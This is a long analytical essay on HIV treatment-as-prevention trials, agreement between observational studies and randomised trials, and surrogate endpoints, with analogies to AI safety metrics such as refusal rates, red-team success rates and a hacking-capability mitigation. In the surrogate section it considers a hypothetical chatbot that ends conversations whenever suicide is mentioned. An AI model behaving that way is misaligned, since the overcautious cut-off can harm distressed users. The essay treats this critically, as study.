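Public descriptions of the risk changed faster than the upper limit on it fell. In *Treatment for HIV prevention, one couple at a time* (2018), Myron Cohen, who led HPTN 052, called the remaining risk "negligible". The Kirby Institute's announcement of the same study, *HIV treatment as prevention is effective in homosexual male couples, study finds*, used "effectively zero". Rodger and colleagues also wrote "effectively zero" in 2019, but in their closing paragraph they endorsed the message that the risk "is zero". Official American advice in *Sexually Transmitted Infections Treatment Guidelines, 2021* (2021) was "no risk". Djiadeu and colleagues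 kept "negligible" in 2023 because that is the category on the Canadian AIDS Society's scale.

The 2019 paper has no new data that distinguish "zero" from "effectively zero". The case for saying "zero" rests partly on the fact that there is still no verified transmission from a person with suppressed virus, and partly on the harm done by hedging. Rodger and colleagues cite a survey of 1,809 people in a drug trial, 91% of whom had fewer than 50 copies. Nine in ten thought they were still infectious to some degree. Such beliefs add to stigma, and some countries still prosecute people who pose no measurable risk. "Zero" is a reasonable public message for reducing these harms, but it is a judgement, because no cohort could prove that the risk is zero.

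It also applies only while the virus stays suppressed. For people on ART with varying viral loads, the 2018 Canadian review estimated a rate of 0.22 transmissions per 100 person-years (interval 0.14 to 0.33). Any large treatment programme includes such people, along with many who have HIV and take no drugs.

### Randomising whole communities

A trial that measures how treatment affects a population cannot simply randomise individuals, because someone assigned to early treatment may protect a partner in the control group. This effect, called interference, makes the groups more alike. In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomise whole communities instead, hoping that most transmission happens inside them.

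Four such trials took place in southern and eastern Africa. All offered widespread testing and early treatment, but they differed in what the control communities received.

| Trial | Place and period | Communities | People with HIV who were suppressed, intervention and control | New infections relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANRS 12249 | South Africa, 2012–2016 | 22 | No gain over control | No reduction |
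| SEARCH | Kenya and Uganda, 2013–2017 | 32 | 79% and 68% | 5% lower (23% lower to 17% higher) |
| Botswana project | Botswana, 2013–2018 | 30 | 88% and 82% | 30% lower |
| PopART, immediate treatment | Zambia and South Africa, 2013–2018 | 7, with 7 controls | 72% and 60% | 7% lower (26% lower to 18% higher) |
| PopART, treatment by local guidelines | As above | 7, with the same controls | 68% and 60% | 30% lower (12% to 45% lower) |

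The largest community trial was HPTN 071 (PopART), which covered about a million people. The investigators grouped 21 communities into seven matched sets of three (Hayes, Donnell and colleagues, 2019, *Impact of a universal testing and treatment intervention on HIV incidence*). In two communities of each set, health workers visited homes every year, offered HIV tests and helped people to start treatment and stay on it. Clinics in one of these two communities offered ART to everyone with HIV, while clinics in the other followed national guidelines on when to start it. The third community received the usual services.

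The investigators followed a random sample of 48,301 adults aged 18 to 44 to count new infections. Between the 12th and 36th months, 553 of them caught HIV. The rates were 1.45 per 100 person-years with immediate treatment, 1.06 with treatment by guidelines and 1.55 in the control communities.

Immediate treatment appeared to do less, even though more people in those communities had suppressed virus. Hayes and colleagues called the result surprising and could not reconcile it with the viral loads. Chance is a likely explanation, because each group contained only seven communities and the two confidence intervals overlap widely. Averaging the two results gives a reduction of about 19%, which the trial was too small to detect reliably. Its planners had used models that predicted a fall of up to 60% with immediate treatment.

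### Why 96% became 30% or less

Efficacy is the effect of a measure in those who receive it. For HIV treatment, that effect is the protection of their partners. The effect on a population also depends on how many more people receive treatment because of the programme, and on how much of the harm comes from people it does not reach. An AI safeguard may likewise block misuse of one system but reduce total misuse by less, because some of the users it blocks move to another system.

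PopART shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that people with suppressed virus infect nobody and everyone else with HIV is equally infectious. If *s*₁ is the share suppressed in the intervention communities and *s*₀ the share in the control communities, the expected reduction in new infections is

1 − (1 − *s*₁) / (1 − *s*₀)

Two years into the trial, 28.1% of people with HIV in the communities offered immediate treatment had unsuppressed virus, compared with 39.8% in the control communities. The formula gives a 29% reduction in infections for immediate treatment and 18% for treatment by guidelines. Even if immediate treatment worked perfectly in everyone it reached, it would therefore have prevented less than a third of infections, because most of the people whose virus it suppressed would have had suppressed virus without it.

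In SEARCH, every community, including the controls, received a testing campaign at the start, which reached 89% of residents, according to *Factors predictive of successful retention in care among HIV-infected men*. *Temporal trends of population viral suppression* reports that suppression rose from 42% to 68% in the control communities and from 42% to 79% in the intervention communities. Using the average of the start and end values, the formula predicts only about 12% fewer infections in the intervention communities over the trial. *Characteristics of HIV seroconverters in the setting of universal test and treat* reports 360 infections in the intervention communities and 344 in the control communities, or 0.77% and 0.81% of residents over three years. These results are compatible with both a 12% reduction and no reduction.

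National guidelines also changed during the trials. PopART's control clinics at first treated people with CD4 counts up to 350, then raised the limit to 500 in 2014 and treated everyone from 2016. By the trial's last year, the policy it was meant to test had become standard care.

The ANRS 12249 trial compared areas that differed little in how many people took HIV treatment. Its 22 areas in rural KwaZulu-Natal held about 28,000 adults, 30% of them with HIV. As *Costs and economies of scale in repeated home-based HIV counselling and testing* explains, staff tested people at home in all the areas, but only the intervention areas offered immediate treatment. This offer did not raise treatment coverage above that in the control areas. *Opportunities and Challenges in HIV Treatment as Prevention Research*, a review of the trial, concludes that it "did not—and could not—demonstrate" fewer infections.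 Ten controlled observational studies in the same district compared people and places with different levels of treatment, and found fewer infections where more people were treated. These studies are open to confounding, but the trial does not contradict them.

**People the programmes missed.** In PopART's control communities, 40% of men with HIV had suppressed virus, compared with 66% of women. Household visits raised the men's share to between 61% and 63%, so nearly four in ten men with HIV could still infect their partners. By 2015 Botswana had almost met the UN's targets: 90% of people with HIV knowing they have it, 90% of those on treatment, and 90% of those on treatment having suppressed virus, or 73% of everyone with HIV. Yet 1.3% of adults were still catching HIV each year, according to *To achieve 95-95-95 targets we must reach men and youth*.

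**Infections from elsewhere.** The Botswana trial covered 30 communities with 7.6% of the national population, and its planners assumed that 20% of sexual partnerships would involve someone from outside the community. Magosi, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption in *Unpacking sources of transmission in HIV prevention trials with deep-sequence pathogen data* by analysing viral sequences from 3,832 participants. They found 82 pairs of a man and a woman in which they could infer who had infected whom. In their model, transmission between communities fell by about 27% with each 100 kilometres of driving distance. They used census data to extend the model to the whole country.

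An estimated 90% of new infections in the intervention communities (interval 80% to 94%) came from people living outside the trial area. Interference between the trial's own communities was small by comparison. About 5% of infections in intervention communities came from control communities, and 2% of infections in control communities came from intervention communities.

These estimates are hard to reconcile with the trial's main result. If 86% of infections in the control communities came from outside the trial area, treating everyone inside it could prevent at most 14% of infections, or 26% if the outside share was at the low end of its confidence interval. The trial found a 30% reduction. Part of the difference may come from circumcision, which the programme also promoted and which protects men wherever their partners live. Chance may also have inflated the 30% figure, which was only borderline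 statistically significant, or the model may overstate the share of infections from outside.

Magosi and colleagues also estimated that offering the programme nationwide would cut infections in the trial communities by 59%. That is plausible, because a national programme would reach the outside partners too, but the estimate is based on only 31 pairs from the period after the programme had begun. Its interval runs from 3% to 87%, and an interval calculated by a second method includes no effect.

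## How often randomised trials confirm observational findings

HPTN 052 found that early treatment reduced linked transmissions by 96%, close to the 92% reduction already estimated from observational studies. People remember the match because it was so close, but one match is little evidence of how far to trust observational findings in general. HIV researchers tested several other observational findings in trials around the same time, with mixed results. The best-known case of a trial reversing an observational finding comes from outside HIV research, in hormone replacement therapy.

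| Question | Observational estimate | Trial result |
|---|---|---|
| Does treating HIV protect partners? | 92% less transmission | 96% less |
| Does circumcision protect men from HIV? | 58% lower risk | 51% to 60% lower in three trials |
| Does genital herpes make HIV easier to catch? | 1.8 to 3.1 times the risk | Herpes drug: 16% higher rate (17% lower to 62% higher) |
| Do injectable contraceptives raise women's risk of HIV? | 40% higher risk | 4% higher than with a copper coil (18% lower to 33% higher) |
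| Should people with HIV start treatment at CD4 counts above 500? | Conflicting | 42 serious illnesses or deaths with immediate treatment, 96 with delay |
| Does hormone replacement therapy prevent heart disease? | 39% lower risk | 24% higher (no change to 54% higher) |

### Circumcision and herpes

Circumcised men in Africa often differ from other men in religion, ethnic group and sexual behaviour. In 2000 Weiss, Quigley and Hayes pooled studies from sub-Saharan Africa and found that adjusting for such differences made circumcision look more protective against HIV. Reviewers for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, concluded in 2003 that confounding could still explain the results. Investigators in South Africa, Kenya and Uganda then randomly assigned about 11,000 men to immediate or delayed circumcision. HIV infected 64 men in the immediate groups and 141 in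 the delayed groups, and all three trials stopped early.

The pooled cohort estimate was correct about both the size and the direction of the effect. The result from a single cohort could still be misleading, as it was among the Rakai couples, where none of the 50 circumcised men caught HIV.

The case for treating herpes to prevent HIV looked at least as good. Genital herpes causes ulcers through which HIV can enter the body, and it attracts the immune cells that HIV infects. In cohorts that recorded herpes before HIV and adjusted for sexual behaviour, women with herpes caught HIV 3.1 times as often as women without it. The ratio was 2.8 for heterosexual men and 1.8 for gay men. Celum, Wald and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of aciclovir on HIV-1 acquisition*, gave the herpes drug aciclovir or a placebo to women in Africa and gay men in Peru and the United States who had herpes but not HIV.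 Among the 3,172 people analysed, 75 caught HIV on the drug and 64 on the placebo. A smaller trial in Tanzania had also found no benefit.

The drug did work against herpes, reducing genital ulcers by 47%. If herpes caused all the extra HIV risk in the cohorts and the drug cut that extra risk by the same 47%, new infections should have fallen by about 32% in women and 21% in gay men. The confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 17%. Confounding is one explanation. People catch herpes and HIV in the same way, so herpes may partly indicate risky sex that participants did not report. Alternatively, herpes may raise the risk through a cause that the drug leaves in place, since HIV's target cells can linger in the skin after an ulcer heals. The trial measured the effect of the drug rather than the effect of having herpes, which the cohorts measured, so it cannot fully settle whether herpes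 raises HIV risk.

A companion trial, from which Donnell and colleagues drew their couples, tested whether the same drug, acyclovir, makes people with HIV less infectious. Celum, Wald and colleagues reported the results in *Acyclovir and Transmission of HIV-1* (2010). The trial enrolled 3,408 African couples in which the partner with HIV also had herpes. Acyclovir reduced herpes ulcers by 73% and the HIV viral load by 44%, but there were 41 linked infections in the drug group and 43 in the placebo group.

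This result is only weak evidence against the observational findings. In Rakai, transmission changed by a factor of 2.45 for each tenfold change in viral load, so a 44% lower load should reduce transmission by about 20%. The trial's confidence interval, which ran from 40% less transmission to 41% more, includes that figure. Celum and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a halving of transmission, which the results ruled out. Ulcers raised the risk of transmission about fourfold per contact, but doctors saw them in only 3% of the infected partners at enrolment, so removing most of them could prevent few infections.

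### Contraceptive injections and the timing of treatment

The apparent increase in HIV risk from injectable contraception was mostly or entirely a false alarm. In 2012 Heffron and colleagues, using data largely from couples in the herpes transmission trial, reported that women who used injections caught HIV about twice as often as women who used no hormonal method. Later reviews pooled the cohorts and estimated an increase of around 40%. Women who rely on an injection have less reason to use condoms, and adjusting for condom use works only if they report it accurately. The question mattered because millions of African women depended on the injections, and withdrawing them would have led to more unwanted pregnancies and deaths in childbirth.

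The 2019 ECHO trial randomly assigned 7,829 women in four African countries to the injection, a copper coil or a hormonal implant. The copper coil contains no hormones, so comparing the injection with the coil came closest to the comparison made in the cohorts. The confidence interval for that comparison excluded a 40% increase in infections. The injection was associated with 23% more infections than the implant, with an interval from 5% fewer to 59% more. ECHO therefore removed most of the concern about injections but could not exclude a modest difference between hormonal methods.

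Doctors had argued since the 1980s about when people with HIV should start treatment for their own benefit. An early trial, Concorde, gave symptom-free patients AZT, then the only HIV drug available, either immediately or once they became ill. Among those treated immediately, 176 of 877 died or developed AIDS, compared with 171 of 872 who waited. Resistance to the single drug had cancelled any advantage of starting early. Although Concorde was randomised, its result did not carry over to later drug combinations.

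Two large cohort analyses of combination therapy, published in April 2009, disagreed about when to start treatment. According to *When to start antiretroviral treatment?*, Kitahata and colleagues studied more than 17,000 North American patients and found substantially more deaths among those who waited until their CD4 count fell below 500. Critics objected that the method favoured early treatment. An international consortium with over 21,000 patients found that waiting until the count was between 250 and 350 was harmful, but found no significant difference at higher counts. American guidelines moved towards earlier treatment, while British ones kept the threshold at 350.

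Some doctors then argued that the evidence for early treatment was already strong enough and that waiting for a trial would harm patients. Phillips and colleagues, who had worked on the consortium's analysis, replied that only a large trial could settle the question. The START trial enrolled nearly 4,700 people with CD4 counts above 500, and in 2015 its monitoring board recommended releasing the results more than a year early. Immediate treatment more than halved the combined rate of serious illness and death. There were too few deaths, 12 with immediate treatment and 21 with deferred treatment, to confirm the survival benefit that Kitahata and colleagues had reported. START supported their advice to treat early, but in 2009 there was no reliable way to tell which of the two cohort analyses to believe.

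### Hormone therapy and the start of follow-up

In the Nurses' Health Study, a long-running American cohort, women taking hormones after the menopause had 39% less coronary heart disease than women who had never taken them. The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to oestrogen and progestin or a placebo, and found more heart disease in the hormone group. Confounding explained part of the difference between the studies, as many epidemiologists first thought, because hormone users tended to be richer and healthier. The way the cohort counted time also mattered a great deal.

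In the trial, the danger was greatest in the first year, when the rate of heart disease was 81% higher with hormones. The cohort study had compared current users with women who had never used hormones, and most current users had already taken them for years. Women who had a heart attack soon after starting often died or stopped treatment, so they dropped out of the group of current users, leaving the women who tolerated the hormones.

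In 2008 Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' data as if they came from a series of trials. Every two years, they compared women who had just started hormones with similar women who had not, and followed both groups from that point. The hazard ratio was now 1.42 for the first two years and 0.96 (interval 0.78 to 1.18) for the whole follow-up. Changing the starting point had removed almost all of the apparent protection, and the interval for the whole follow-up overlapped with the trial's.

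Counting follow-up from the wrong time can also make a useless drug look good. Suppose that 1,000 patients receive a diagnosis and 100 die within six months, before anyone has had the drug. Half of the 900 survivors then start taking it, and 45 people in each half die over the next six months. An analyst who sorts patients by whether they ever took the drug will find that 45 of the 450 who took it died within a year of diagnosis (10%), compared with 145 of the 550 who did not (26%).

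| Group | Patients | Deaths in the year | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever took the drug | 450 | 45 | 10% |
| Never took it | 550 | 145 | 26% |

Among people who survived the first six months, 45 of the 450 who got the drug died, as did 45 of the 450 who didn't. The drug seems to prevent 62% of deaths when earlier deaths are included, because people had to survive six months to get it, so all the early deaths were counted in the other group. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias.

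Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, cite a review that found immortal time bias in 57% of observational studies. They also describe a Swedish study of whether kidney patients live longer if they start dialysis early, a question the IDEAL trial had already answered. When the Swedish researchers copied the trial's design, their estimates agreed with its results, but conventional analyses of the same records gave estimates in the opposite direction.

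### Copying the design of a trial

Researchers now call this approach target trial emulation. They first describe the randomised trial they would like to run, then imitate it as closely as possible with existing records.

1. Write the trial's protocol: who may join, which treatments to compare, when follow-up begins and ends, what counts as the outcome and how to analyse it.
2. Find a counterpart in the records for each part of the protocol. Nobody in ordinary care takes a placebo, for example, so researchers may use patients starting another drug that should not affect the outcome.
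3. Make each person's eligibility, start of treatment and start of follow-up coincide. This prevents immortal time bias and keeps long-term users out of the comparison.
4. Imitate randomisation. Researchers often calculate a propensity score, the probability that someone with a given set of recorded characteristics would get the treatment. They then match each treated person with someone who had nearly the same score but got the alternative.
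5. Check that the matched groups are similar and large enough before looking at any results, and register the protocol publicly so that nobody can adjust it afterwards to get a preferred answer.
6. Run the analysis, and test it on control outcomes whose answer is already known. If two heart drugs should make no difference to pneumonia but one group has less of it, the groups probably differ in some other way.

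Matching can balance only what the records contain, so an emulation may still be confounded. Wang and Schneeweiss's *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* reports on RCT-DUPLICATE (2023), a project that tested the method by emulating 32 drug trials with American insurance claims. Researchers matched patients on more than 100 characteristics. These five examples show what adjustment achieved, with effects given as hazard ratios.

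| Trial | Treatment | Records, before matching | Records, after matching | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes drug | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| HORIZON-PFT | Osteoporosis drug | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| SAVOR-TIMI | Diabetes drug | 0.65 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| IMPACT | Inhaler for chronic lung disease | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| CAROLINA | Diabetes drug | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Matching removed most of a large bias for LEADER but only about half of the bias for SAVOR-TIMI. In SAVOR-TIMI's emulation, a much cheaper class of older drugs stood in for the placebo. The users of those drugs were probably poorer, and insurance claims contain little information about income. CAROLINA and one other trial were still under way when the researchers registered their emulations and produced their estimates. Both predictions agreed with the trials' results.

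The emulated estimate fell within the trial's confidence interval in 66% of cases. If a trial were repeated at the same size, the second estimate would fall within the first trial's interval about 83% of the time, so the emulations agreed with trials moderately less often than repeat trials would. The correlation between the emulated and trial estimates was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation, but leaving out one or two unusual pairs could move it anywhere from 0.44 to 0.86.

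Agreement depended heavily on how closely the researchers could copy the trial. In the 16 closest emulations, the correlation was 0.93, and 88% of the estimates fell within the trial's interval. In the other 16, the figures were 0.53 and 50%. Wang and Schneeweiss drew this distinction after seeing the results, which makes it less convincing than a prediction. But the individual failures have plausible explanations. For example, patients in the IMPACT trial had to stop their existing medicine when they joined, which can make lung disease flare up. Patients in ordinary care rarely stop in that way, so the trial and the insurance records measured the effects of different changes in treatment.

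*Design differences explain variation in results between randomized trials* examines the same project statistically. Wang and colleagues summarise it as finding that three features explained much of the disagreement: starting treatment in hospital, where claims do not record drugs; stopping earlier medicines at the start of the trial; and benefits that took a long time to appear.

Wang and colleagues' review covers 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies. The correlation between their results was only 0.58 overall, but 0.83 among the 62 closest emulations. This supports RCT-DUPLICATE's finding in a broader set of studies, though the set includes some of RCT-DUPLICATE's own pairs. Every emulation was published after the trial it copied, and only 35% of the studies had a public protocol. Researchers who already know a trial's result may keep refining their analysis until it matches,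 or leave a failure unpublished, so these correlations probably overstate how well emulations reproduce trial results.

### Averages over many questions

RCT-DUPLICATE's researchers deliberately chose trials they thought they could copy using insurance records, which suit some questions much better than others. Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues (2024) covered a broader range of studies in their Cochrane review, *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs*. Their main analysis combines 34 reviews that each compared trials with observational studies of the same treatments. On average, the two kinds of estimate differed by a factor of only 1.08, with an interval of 1.01 to 1.15.

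An average near 1 does not by itself vindicate observational research, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In 11 of the 34 reviews, trials and observational studies did not agree on average. The results also varied so much between reviews that Toews and colleagues had low confidence in the overall figure.

Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions*, compared the two types of evidence on 346 questions about drugs. They again found no strong tendency for observational and other non-randomised studies to exaggerate or understate benefits. But on 35% of the questions, one type of study gave an odds ratio at least twice as favourable as the other. Much of this disagreement was noise, because many of the studies were small. The difference was statistically significant on 15.6%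 of the questions, compared with the roughly 5% expected if both types of study were measuring the same thing.

The two types of study reached different statistical conclusions on 38% of the questions, usually because one found a clear benefit and the other was inconclusive. One found clear benefit and the other clear harm on only 4 of the 346 questions. Hormone therapy is a poor guide to what usually happens, because a trial is more likely to leave an observational finding uncertain than to reverse it.

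The pattern is similar in diet research, despite its poor reputation for such agreement. *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* pairs 54 trials with cohort studies and finds an average ratio of 1.00 between their effect estimates, but the expected range for a new pair is 0.64 to 1.56. This range matters more than the average to a policymaker, who has to decide about one diet or one drug.

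The Swiss Commission had observational evidence but no trial result to compare it with, so none of these averages quite fits its position. The closest comparison is a study by Hemkens and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite. It covers 16 questions on which researchers had analysed routine health records before any trial reported. Those early analyses overstated the reduction in deaths by a factor of 1.31 on average. The sample is small, but it suggests that observational evidence is less accurate when no trial has yet reported.

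### Advertising experiments at Facebook

Digital companies hold far more data about their users than doctors hold about patients, so they might hope to adjust for everything that matters. Gordon and colleagues tested this at Facebook, which often runs advertising campaigns as experiments by randomly preventing some users from seeing the advertisement. Comparing these users with the rest gives the true effect. The researchers then set the control group aside and tried to recover that effect by comparing users who saw the advertisement with users who could have seen it but did not.

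Their first study, in 2019, covered 15 campaigns and 500 million user observations. In half the campaigns, every observational method misjudged the increase in purchases by a factor of about three. In 2023 Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer repeated the comparison with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 recorded characteristics per user. They tested two observational methods. One matched users on propensity scores. The other used machine learning to predict who would see the advertisement and who would respond anyway, then looked for a relationship between the differences in exposure and response that the predictions didn't explain.

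| What users did | Experiment | Machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| An intermediate step | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| A final step, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The figures are each method's median estimate of the increase caused by advertising. Even the better method overstated the effect on final steps almost fivefold.

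Facebook's software shows an advertisement to the people it predicts will respond, when it predicts they will. People who spend more time online also see more advertisements and buy more things. Thousands of recorded characteristics did not capture these differences well enough. A chatbot's crisis message also reaches a selected group, because distress triggers it. An AI developer with rich data on its users should not assume that adjustment will work better than it did at Facebook.

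### What predicts agreement

Bias is less likely to account for a large effect than a small one. The machine-learning estimate for early steps was too high by a factor of about 1.4 (1.83 divided by 1.29). An error of that size is large compared with an advertising effect, but it would move Donnell and colleagues' rate ratio for HIV treatment only from 0.08 to 0.11. Even the largest error from matching, a factor of about 2.3, would leave a reduction of 81%.

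However, the size of an association alone does not reliably predict whether trials will confirm it. In the cohorts, women with herpes had three times the risk of HIV, a stronger association than the one for circumcision (E-values of 5.7 and 4.2). Yet the trials confirmed the benefit of circumcision and found none from treating herpes. The two differ in how people come to have them. Many African men are circumcised by custom as boys, long before they could be exposed to HIV, whereas people catch herpes through the same behaviour that exposes them to HIV. Knowing why some people got a measure and others did not may therefore be more useful than knowing the size of the association.

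The same reasoning may help explain why observational studies do reasonably well on side effects. Golder, Loke and Bland (2011), in *Meta-analyses of Adverse Effects Data Derived from Randomised Controlled Trials*, found no difference on average between the risks reported in trials and in observational studies. Doctors rarely choose a drug based on an unexpected side effect, so the patients who take it are less likely to differ from other patients in their risk of that effect. They are more likely to differ in how much the drug would help them, because doctors prescribe it to the people they think will benefit.

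A clear start of follow-up removes the errors that misled researchers about hormones and dialysis. Good measurement of the outcome also matters. Wang and colleagues found closer agreement with trials where records captured the outcome reliably, although that link could be due to chance. In the pair that disagreed most, the emulation counted deaths over 25 days and the trial over 30. A study can meet all these conditions and still be wrong. The design features in Wang and colleagues' final statistical model explained only about 10% of the variation in agreement.

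By 2010 the cohorts of couples treated for HIV met most of these conditions. The effect was very large, the main known bias made treatment look less effective, and regular HIV tests with genetic comparison measured the outcome reliably. Their weakness was that follow-up often started too late to include the partners most easily infected. A careful reader could have expected HPTN 052 to find a large reduction, but had much less reason to expect a figure within four percentage points of the cohorts' estimate.

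## Measuring harm: viral load, genetic linkage and their counterparts in AI

The researchers who studied couples with HIV could use viral load to tell within weeks whether treatment was working, and genetic comparison to tell whether a new infection had come from the treated partner. AI developers have plenty of quick measurements, such as how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, but little evidence of how these relate to harm. They have nothing as reliable as genetic comparison for tracing a death or a cyberattack back to their product.

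### When a surrogate can stand in for harm

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a valid surrogate, quoted in *Informed decision‐making*. Under this definition, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. In practice, researchers check four conditions, listed in *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*.

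1. The treatment improves the true outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
4. Once the analyst accounts for the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the true outcome.

The fourth condition means that the treatment affects the true outcome only through the surrogate. Two people with the same viral load should then be equally infectious, whether or not drugs lowered it. The Swiss Commission had to assume this when it applied data from untreated Ugandans to patients on ART. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard very high and probably unrealistic. Checking three of the four conditions also requires data on the true outcome, so nobody can validate a surrogate without first measuring the harm it is supposed to stand in for.

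Viral load comes close to meeting the standard. In the Rakai data, transmission changed by a factor of 2.45 for each tenfold change in viral load. As a rough estimate, lowering a typical HPTN 052 participant's load from 25,000 copies to 400 should therefore prevent about 80% of transmissions, and lowering it to 40 should prevent 92%, compared with the 96% reduction the trial found.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) provided the best-known example of a surrogate that failed. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are unusually likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and they reasoned that these drugs must also prevent sudden deaths. NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) reports that doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions and that many thought a placebo trial would be unethical.

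CAST went ahead anyway, and over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to Journal Watch. The investigators had randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the drugs had improved the surrogate as doctors hoped. Extra beats were a sign of danger, but suppressing them with these drugs made death more likely, and the investigators could not identify why.

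A surrogate that works for one treatment can fail for another. Many drugs that lower cholesterol also prevent heart attacks. Hormone replacement therapy lowers cholesterol too, but the women who took it in the Women's Health Initiative had more heart disease.

Surrogate measures of AI safety could fail in similar ways. A marker may accompany safety without producing it, as when carefully designed products use cautious wording but adding that wording to a carelessly designed one doesn't make it safer. A mitigation may also block one route to harm and leave others open, as when an attacker who is blocked on one model switches to another.

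A mitigation may also cause harm that the surrogate does not measure. A chatbot that ended the conversation whenever a user mentioned suicide would have a perfect refusal rate, but a developer who counted only refusals would not learn whether ending those conversations harmed users. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, point out that imposed endings in psychotherapy are associated with poorer outcomes, and that a dropped call to a crisis line can interrupt someone who is calming down. They add that this does not prove any particular chatbot rule harmful.

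### What AI safety scores measure

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 sets of safety tests. Of these, 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates and 68% on single exchanges rather than conversations. Few related their scores to any measurement outside the test.

Multiplying a model's failure rate by how often real users make the request gives a better estimate of exposure to harmful answers. An older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of hateful ones. In a collection of real chats, about 5 requests in 10,000 concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 concerned hate. At those rates, about one request in 90,000 overall would get a harmful answer about self-harm, and about one in 15,000 would get a hateful answer. The second rate is about six times the first, although the refusal rates differ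 by less than three percentage points. The effect of those answers on the people who read them is still unknown.

Even as a description of the model, a refusal score may combine several traits. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, found that several dimensions predicted models' responses far better than a single tendency to refuse.

Developers often judge a filter by its recall, the share of dangerous requests it catches, but a filter that blocks everything has perfect recall. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a version of this problem on R-Judge, a test in which models label records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. A rule that always answered "unsafe" scored better than five of the models. Recall is also much harder to measure after deployment than in a test, because nobody knows how many dangerous requests got through.

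Red teams are testers who try to make a system misbehave, and they usually report the share of their attacks that succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons of these rates are like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time. A tester who tries it once per prompt will report a success rate of 1%, while one who makes 100 independent attempts per prompt and counts the prompt as a success if any of them works will report about 63% for the same system.

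*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a high success rate does not make a red team's failures informative either. If a team can break 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of acceptable ones, its failure to break a new system multiplies by nine the odds that the system is acceptable. If it can also break 85% of acceptable systems, its failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. Both papers examine what attack rates reveal about a system, but neither connects those rates to injuries or losses.

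Ratings by clinicians seem closer to the harm. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used language models to play users with conditions such as psychosis or depression in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. An AI judge scored the replies, and 27 clinicians rated a sample of them. Two clinicians rating the same exchange agreed only modestly (correlation 0.41), and the AI judge agreed with individual clinicians slightly better (0.49). "Clinically validated" here means the AI judge's scores match clinicians' opinions about as well as those opinions match each other. No patients took part, so the study could not link worse ratings to worse outcomes.

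Scores can mislead further when analysts turn them into estimates of harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues estimated the potential harm from chatbots' replies to American teenagers in scenarios involving suicide attempts. Their estimate for one OpenAI model was about 14 times that for one of Anthropic's, although both models gave inadequate replies in 12.5% of cases. The difference came mostly from assumptions about how many teenagers use each product. Such estimates are useful for deciding where to look first, but they don't show which product has better safeguards.

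### A hacking score without a harm outcome

Capability scores measure what a system could do for someone who wanted to misuse it. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). Moonshot had removed cybersecurity material from the training data. In the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the mitigation (InternetUA, *Щоб не озброїти хакерів*, 2026, relaying a Reuters report).

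Comparing two versions of one model is a good way to measure an effect on a surrogate. It supplies one of Prentice's four conditions.

| Condition | Early HIV treatment and viral load | Kimi's training data and hacking score |
|---|---|---|
| The measure changes the surrogate | 89% of patients below 400 copies after three months | 81% instead of 90.5% |
| The measure reduces the harm | 96% fewer linked infections | Not measured |
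| The surrogate predicts the harm | 2.45 times the transmission for each tenfold rise | Not measured |
| The whole effect runs through the surrogate | Plausible: no linked infections during stable suppression | Not measured |

Without knowing how test scores relate to harm, we can't tell whether the drop of 9.5 points prevents a little harm or a lot. If an attacker needs one success and can try twice, the chance of success falls only from 99% to 96%. If an attack needs ten successes in a row, it falls from 37% to 12%, a reduction of two-thirds. Both calculations assume that each attempt has the same chance of success as a test item and that attempts are independent, which may not be true of real attacks.

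The mitigation's apparent effect also depends on the comparison. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous Kimi model scored 33%, so attackers who upgrade get a much more capable tool despite the mitigation. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that extend the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks. Whether it succeeded depends on what attackers could already get elsewhere, which a test of Kimi alone cannot establish.

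### From tests to real conversations

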